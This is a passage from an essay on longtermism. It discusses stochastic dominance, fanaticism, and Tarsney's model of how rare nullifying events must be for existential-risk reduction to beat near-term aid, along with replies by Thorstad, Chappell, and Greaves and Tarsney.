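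We can fix this by considering every set of outcomes that includes everything better than any of its members, and comparing the options' chances of producing an outcome in each set. B is certain to produce an outcome at least as good as one or other of the two careers, while A has only a half chance of doing so, so A no longer dominates. Tarsney's proofs are unaffected because his theorems measure value with real numbers, and the two definitions agree in that case.

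### Infinite totals

Infinite rewards cause problems for expected value theory. If one option offers a 0.9 chance of eternal bliss and another offers a 0.1 chance, and neither risks eternal misery, both have infinite expected value and the theory treats them as equally good. If an option carries some chance of both bliss and misery, its expected value is undefined. Stochastic dominance handles the simple cases, since a higher chance of bliss with no higher chance of misery makes an option better.

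Undefined expected values may be common even if every outcome is finite. In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. When the first head comes on toss *n*, the player gains 2ⁿ/*n* if *n* is odd and loses that amount if *n* is even. Weighted by their probabilities, the payoffs are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and their sum depends on the order in which we add them. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution over the total value of the future that has the same problem. Every option would then have an undefined expected value, and expected value theory would imply that no option is better than any other. He thinks a strong enough extension of the theory can solve the problem, though several existing extensions can't.

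If only the background lacks an expected value, Tarsney can accept Wilkinson's point, because ordinary gambles can still be dominant against a Cauchy background, which has no expected value. But Wilkinson is concerned with the future that our own options may shape. If the simple payoffs themselves have extremely heavy tails in both directions, we can't compare expected upside with expected downside, and dominance may often fail to rank the options.

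A universe with infinitely many inhabitants is a more serious threat. If it contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, its total value is undefined, so our choices can't raise it. In "Longtermism in an Infinite World", Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that there are reasonable ways to extend the usual theories of value to such universes. Many of these let us reason as if only the finite part that we can affect existed. This helps longtermists, but it is a problem for the argument from background uncertainty, which depends entirely on the part that we can't affect.

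Stochastic dominance compares what one option yields in one possible universe with what another option yields in a quite different one, which is a problem if we can rank two infinite universes only when they differ in finitely many places. Uncertainty about the remote parts would then no longer help, because a good result in one possible universe couldn't make up for a bad result in another. A gamble would dominate only if it did so with no background at all, and any credence in such universes would be enough to block the argument. To avoid this, Tarsney needs a way of ranking infinite universes whose remote contents differ everywhere. Some theories provide one, for example by comparing the value in ever larger regions of space, but they are controversial.

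### How Tarsney's view has changed

Tarsney's later work puts less weight on the radical claim that avoiding dominated options is all that rationality requires. *Expected Value, to a Point: Moral Decision-Making under Background Uncertainty* keeps the two main results, about ordinary gambles and about extreme ones, but its argument no longer needs that claim. It treats dominance as a principle that nearly everyone already accepts. Its conclusions are also compatible with the orthodox view that a moral agent must maximize expected utility, because every utility function that increases with value ranks a dominant option above the option it dominates.

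In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2025), Tarsney asks whether we could go further and require people to turn long shots down. He points out that real choices are rarely between a certain good and a tiny chance of a huge one, the comparison used in most discussions of fanaticism. When you decide whether to vote, for example, your candidate already has some middling chance of winning, which your vote would raise very slightly. You could instead spend the hour watching television and be a little happier whoever wins. Someone who fully opposes fanaticism must therefore hold that some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability from one outcome to another, however much the outcomes differ in value and however likely each already is.

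He proves that this general view conflicts with three very weak principles:

- Any outcome could be made better or worse.
- A better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse outcome for certain.
- Preferences don't run in a circle.

To see the conflict, suppose that someone always prefers saving one life for certain to shifting a one-in-a-million probability from one outcome to another, whatever is at stake. Suppose also that there are a million equally likely states. The first trade saves one life in every state but loses a million lives in state 1. She accepts, because the loss has only a one-in-a-million probability. The second trade is the same, except that the loss is in state 2, and so on. After a million trades, each state has gained a million lives and lost a million, so she is back where she began, although she strictly preferred every step. If each loss were two million lives,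 the trades would leave her with a certain net loss of a million lives.

Two theories reputed to avoid fanaticism escape the circle only because they do not oppose fanaticism in this general sense. One caps utility. If the world will probably go very well, it is already near the cap, so saving one more life adds almost nothing, and a minute reduction in the risk of disaster can be worth more. The other ignores the very best and very worst possibilities, up to some small total probability. If a disaster has a probability of 20 per cent, most of that probability is not ignored, so the theory can give a tiny reduction in it as much weight as expected value does.

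Tarsney argues against the view that rationality requires us to refuse long shots, but this doesn't mean that rationality requires us to take them. A person may turn down a one-in-a-million chance of a magnificent future without committing herself to the same choice from every starting point. Somewhere in the series of a million trades she must stop preferring the next one, but she may choose where. The stochastic dominance theory fits this well, because each trade leaves expected value unchanged, so neither option can dominate the other and she may accept or refuse.

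In his 2026 book, Tarsney calls the resulting position Constrained Permissivism. It allows a rational person to maximize the expectation of a capped utility function, or to have no settled preference between some long shots and some sure things. She cannot rationally oppose fanaticism in the fully general sense, or be a thoroughgoing fanatic, because of the coin games described above. The restriction on thoroughgoing fanaticism is new, since the 2020 theory allowed a person to take every long shot with the higher expected value.

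It is less clear whether unsettled preferences will remain part of the view. The University of Toronto's *Christian Tarsney* page lists a forthcoming paper with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears called *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. Incompleteness is the technical name for having unsettled preferences. If rational preferences can't be unsettled, a person can still decline extreme long shots by capping her utility, but she would have to accept the odd choices a cap implies near its limit.

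## How long a difference to the future must last

The epistemic challenge is a serious problem for longtermism if, as we look further ahead, our ability to predictably influence the future shrinks faster than the future's importance grows.

Tarsney compares the two with a model of one common kind of longtermist project. A favourable result would answer both the epistemic challenge, which holds that our problem is ignorance, and the control challenge, which holds that it is lack of power. An unfavourable result couldn't show which of these is the problem.

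### Persistent differences

Most longtermist projects aim to make a persistent difference. They try to put the world in a better state that then lasts, when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. Preventing human extinction is one example, and winning constitutional protection for some right is another. The expected value of such a project depends on four factors:

- **Importance:** how much better the target state is than the alternative at any given time.
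- **Tractability:** how much we can raise the probability of the target state.
- **Persistence of the better state:** how long it would last.
- **Persistence of the worse state:** how long the world would otherwise have stayed in it.

If a campaign wins a right that the country would have adopted thirty years later anyway, the campaign made only thirty years' difference, however long the right lasts. A difference can also last without being valuable. Anyone can bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground and be fairly sure that it will still be there in a million years, but doing so won't make anyone better off.

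Tarsney concentrates on the two kinds of persistence because he thinks doubts about them are the greatest threat to longtermism. These doubts can reduce the estimated value of a longtermist intervention by many orders of magnitude, but general doubts about whether well-meaning people can change the world count just as much against aid that helps people next year.

He represents these doubts with nullifying events, later events independent of our action after which it no longer makes a difference to the state of the world. If we prevent human extinction, for example, a later catastrophe that destroys humanity anyway would be a nullifying event. The difference would also end at the point when, had we died out, another intelligent species would have evolved on Earth or a civilization from elsewhere would have arrived to take our place.

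If nullifying events occur at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the probability that none has occurred after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). If *r* is 0.001, an effect has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. Economists' discount rates reduce future benefits in the same way, but the reduction here reflects only the chance that our action no longer makes a difference, and future people count as much as present ones.

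### The model

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. The near-term option is public health in poor countries. Vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so the money saves about 333 lives. At 30 quality-adjusted life years each, that comes to 10,000 such years, which he uses as his unit of value. The long-term option reduces existential risk, for instance through research on new pathogens. It aims to make it more likely that an intelligent civilization exists a thousand years from now. Tarsney treats that date as the start of the far future and measures time in his model from it.

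If humanity eventually settles other star systems, the expected value of the long-term option is

EV(L) = *p* × ∫₀^(*t_f*) [*v_e* + *v_s* · *n*((*t* − *t_l*)*s*)] e^(−*rt*) d*t*.

The square brackets contain the value that civilization produces per year at time *t*, on Earth and around other stars. The exponential factor is the probability that our action still matters at that time. The integral adds up the product of these two over time, and *p* is the probability that the money makes the difference.

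| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Increase in the probability of surviving the next thousand years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| *t_f* | Time after which the action can no longer matter | 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out |
| *v_e* | Value of civilization on Earth per year | 600,000 units, about today's level |
| *v_s* | Value per settled star per year | 30,000 units, or 300 million happy people |
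| *t_l* | Start of interstellar settlement | 0, a thousand years from now |
| *s* | Speed of settlement | A tenth of the speed of light |
| *n*(*x*) | Number of stars within *x* light years of Earth | Depends on the density of stars |
| *r* | Nullifying events per year | Left open |

Within 130,000 light years of Earth, which covers essentially the whole Milky Way, *n*(*x*) = (4/3)π*x*³*d_g*, where *d_g* is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ stars per cubic light year. Beyond that, the density falls to *d_s* = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so *n*(*x*) = (4/3)π[*x*³*d_s* + (130,000)³(*d_g* − *d_s*)]. Before settlement begins, *n* is zero.

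To estimate *p*, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour in that time to the task. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would provide 10¹⁶ hours. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻¹² of the total, so he takes it to raise the chance of survival by at least that fraction of one percentage point, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

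Tarsney calls the result almost certainly far too pessimistic, because early efforts should achieve more than the average. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimates for biosecurity spending imply a *p* between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and an estimate by Benjamin Todd implies 10⁻⁷.

The second version of the model assumes that humanity never settles other stars and that the value of civilization stays constant:

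EV(L) = *p* · *v_e* ∫₀^(*t_f*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*.

Here *t_f* is only 500 million years, after which the Sun may have made Earth uninhabitable.

### How rare nullifying events must be

The near-term option is worth exactly 1 unit, so the long-term option wins wherever its value is above 1.

| *r* per year | Value with space settlement | Value if Earth-bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
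| 10⁻³ | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 449 billion | 1.19 |

If humanity settles space, the long-term option is better as long as the rate of nullifying events, *r*, is below about 0.000135 per year, or one every 7,400 years on average. If humanity stays on Earth, *r* must be below about 0.000000012 per year, or one every 83 million years.

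The bare integrals show why the two versions differ so much. If value stays constant, the total is ∫₀^∞ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 1/*r*, so dividing *r* by 10 multiplies it by 10. If value grows with the cube of time, the total is ∫₀^∞ *t*³e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 6/*r*⁴, so dividing *r* by 10 multiplies it by 10,000. This is because the difference we make lasts ten times as long on average, and in that time settlers spread ten times as far in each of three dimensions, reaching a thousand times as many stars. The full model departs from this pattern once settlers reach the edge of the Milky Way, after 1.3 million years, because stars beyond it are about 76,000 times sparser.

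This also makes the space settlement threshold less sensitive to the other inputs. If *p* were 10,000 times higher, the threshold for *r* would rise only about tenfold with space settlement, but 10,000-fold in the Earth-bound version. More favorable inputs can therefore strengthen the Earth-bound case considerably. Tarsney calculates that if *p* were 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system eventually supported a hundred times as much value as today, the long-term option would win at any *r* below about 0.006.

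Tarsney is fairly confident that *r* is below 0.01 per year, but sees no clear reason to rule out a rate as low as 10⁻²⁰. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of is from Martin Rees, who gives humanity an even chance of surviving the century, or a risk of about 0.007 per year. The space settlement threshold is equivalent to a risk of about 1.3 per cent per century. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests in *x risk agnosticism* that anything from 0.1 to 5 per cent is a reasonable estimate of existential risk this century. If such risks continued indefinitely, the long-term option would be worth about 33,000 units at 0.1 per cent per century and about 0.005 units at 5 per cent.

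Even when the long-term option is better, most of its value can arise much sooner than billions of years from now. At an *r* of 10⁻⁵, 99 per cent of it arises within the first million years. Tarsney therefore suggests that we should perhaps be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years.

### When the rate is uncertain

We should average the value of the long-term option over all the rates we think possible, rather than check which side of the threshold our best guess for *r* falls on. Low rates dominate that average. An online essay, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, discusses an annual extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, which the economist Nicholas Stern used, and Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. Suppose we give equal credence to rates of 0.001 and 0.0001. With space settlement, the long-term option is worth 0.00034 units at the first rate and 3.3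 at the second, so on average it is worth about 1.7 and wins. If we averaged the two rates first, we would value the option at about 0.004 units and wrongly conclude that it loses.

Uncertainty about *r* also makes the effective rate fall over time. Each millennium without a nullifying event is evidence that such events are rare, so the expected rate is lower after a long period of stability than it is today.

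Tarsney proposes minimum credences that he thinks any reasonable person should have. He doesn't try to give a complete probability distribution for every parameter, because the result would depend heavily on guesses about the extremes. If we assign a probability of at least one in a thousand to space settlement, and at least one in a thousand to an *r* of 10⁻⁶ or less given settlement, the long-term option is worth at least 47 units.

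He then adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of settlement at 80 per cent of the speed of light or faster. He also adds a one-in-a-million chance that future people surround stars with structures that capture their energy to run simulated minds, with the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives per star at any time. Together the four credences raise the minimum to 160 billion units. A referee replied that the last two possibilities might deserve probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident. The long-term option still wins without them if we accept the first two.

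This makes the case for longtermism stronger but also more Pascalian. The minimum of 47 units comes almost entirely from a one-in-a-million scenario in which the money has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference, so the combined probability is 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Tarsney measures how Pascalian a choice is by discarding the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to the same small probability at each end, and finding the smallest such probability that changes which option is best. On pessimistic assumptions, that probability might be 10⁻¹⁸ or less. For someone who accepts a *p* of 10⁻⁷ and thinks each of the favourable conditions is more likely than not, it might be 10⁻⁸ or more.

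Tarsney concludes that the epistemic challenge is serious but not fatal. Longtermism seems robust for people who maximize expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities. To accept longtermism, others need more favourable views about the facts, which are plausible but far from obvious. He leaves open whether longtermism would hold up as well if our evidence supported only vague probabilities, or if we couldn't even conceive of the developments that will matter most.

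### High risk and the time of perils

People who want to prevent existential catastrophe often stress how high the risk is. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that if the risk stays high, preventing one catastrophe is worth less, because humanity will probably soon suffer another.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *q*, which is a risk per century, unlike Tarsney's annual rate. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*q*, or five centuries' worth at a risk of 20 per cent. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting through by *fq*, so it is worth *fq* × *v*/*q* = *fv*. The level of risk cancels out, and even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century of human life.

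If an action instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, as in Tarsney's model, its value is inversely proportional to *q*. A high risk lowers the value of reducing risk even more when the future's value grows over time. If value grows with the cube of time from now on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 present centuries when *q* is 20 per cent, but 75 billion when *q* is 0.02 per cent.

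Tarsney's calculation supports this reasoning. A risk of 20 per cent per century equals an *r* of about 0.0022 per year, about sixteen times his space settlement threshold. At that rate, the long-term option is worth about a fifty-thousandth as much as the near-term one. But his *r* describes the world after the next thousand years, so today's level of risk may be a poor guide to it.

Many people who think the present risk is high also think it will fall. On this view we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, which will end if we learn to manage our technology. Thorstad accepts that this would make prevention much more valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent per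 century, the cut is worth 160 centuries. If it lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth three, and if it lasts fifty, only a tenth of one. (These figures assume no growth in value.)

He doubts that we have good reason to expect such a fall:

- **Greater wisdom:** Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how this would reduce the risk so much. Even uniting the world under one government would multiply the number of people each large country looks after by no more than about twenty.
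- **Wealth:** In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model blames consumption for the risk, when the worst dangers come from technology, and that real societies neglect safety.
- **Space settlement:** Colonies on other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks this century at 1 in 10,000, against a total existential risk of 1 in 6, and an engineered disease could travel to nearby colonies.

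These are good reasons not to be confident that the risk will fall, but they may not be enough to defeat longtermism. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad's own figures illustrate this. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that the danger will last fifty centuries, and think there is a 1 per cent chance that it will last only two. The cut in risk is then worth 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160 ≈ 1.7 centuries, nearly all of which comes from the unlikely case. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, another online reply, adds that the argument against longtermism works only if the chance of nearly eliminating the risk is almost zero.

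A sceptic can answer that 1 per cent is a high probability to give a prediction about thousands of centuries. If the risk had to fall separately in each century, the probability that it stayed low throughout would be tiny. But whatever made one century safe, such as self-sufficient settlements around many stars, would probably protect the next as well. A credence well below 1 per cent may still be reasonable, but dismissing lasting safety altogether would require positive evidence that it is nearly impossible, and Thorstad's criticisms don't provide that.

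Longtermism also doesn't need prevention to have astronomical value. Todd estimates that $100 billion could lower extinction risk from, say, 4 per cent to 3. Suppose these are risks for this century. In Thorstad's simplest model, spending $1 million would then be worth about 1.5 million quality-adjusted life years at today's population, 150 times Tarsney's near-term benchmark. If the risk stayed at 4 per cent per century, about two-thirds of that value would still lie more than a thousand years ahead. With Tarsney's lower bound for *p*, however, the near-term option is far better in the same model, so the estimate of what money can achieve matters as much here as the long-run risk.

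### More than existential risk?

All these calculations assume that survival is good. Tarsney worries that civilization might survive but not keep its good features, drifting instead between good and bad values or institutions, so that the expected value of its survival would be close to zero. He doubts this, because the good and bad would have to balance almost exactly. But if they don't balance, the bad could outweigh the good, and then preventing extinction would do harm.

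One response is to try to improve future values and institutions directly. Judging by the model, this will usually be less valuable than preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform or achieve it without our help. With space settlement, a tenfold higher nullifying rate can reduce a project's value 10,000-fold. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues instead that many other projects rival existential risk reduction, because values and institutions may become locked in this century. After that, a good or bad start could last as long as extinction. If that happens, *r* will be low for these projects too, but it is difficult to know in advance which changes will become permanent.

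In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) distinguish two versions of longtermism, and they think the usual arguments support only the minimal one. Minimal longtermism is the view that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should put much more effort into reducing a few technological risks of existential catastrophe. Expansive longtermism is the view that many kinds of project can greatly improve the far future, that the far future matters most in nearly every decision, and that this would remain true even if we spent more than half the world's income on improving it.

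Even the minimal view covers a wide range of work, since better health systems and forecasting would also reduce existential risk. Beyond the minimal view, Greaves and Tarsney find it particularly promising to invest money for philanthropists to spend much later and to promote space settlement. They are less impressed by attempts to speed up economic growth, which may only bring us sooner to a level we would have reached anyway. They are very uncertain about efforts to change moral values, since people have competed to do this for thousands of years and nothing makes a change in values as permanent as extinction is.

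Everyday decisions are harder to assess. A nutritious breakfast might make you slightly more productive, which might slightly affect economic growth and so the far future. If the stakes are astronomical, even this small effect could matter more than how much you enjoy the meal. Greaves and Tarsney consider the argument inconclusive because nobody knows how quickly such indirect effects fade.

How much we should spend on preventing existential catastrophe depends on how much better prevention is than the alternatives. Greaves and Tarsney assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, and that the world now spends 0.001 per cent of its income on prevention. If an extra dollar of prevention does ten times as much good as giving it to someone who lives on $500 a year, the best share of world income to spend on prevention is about 0.25 per cent.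 If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best share is about 71 per cent. It seems to them that some longtermists put the ratio at ten or less and others at 10,000 or more, and they think the evidence permits both views.
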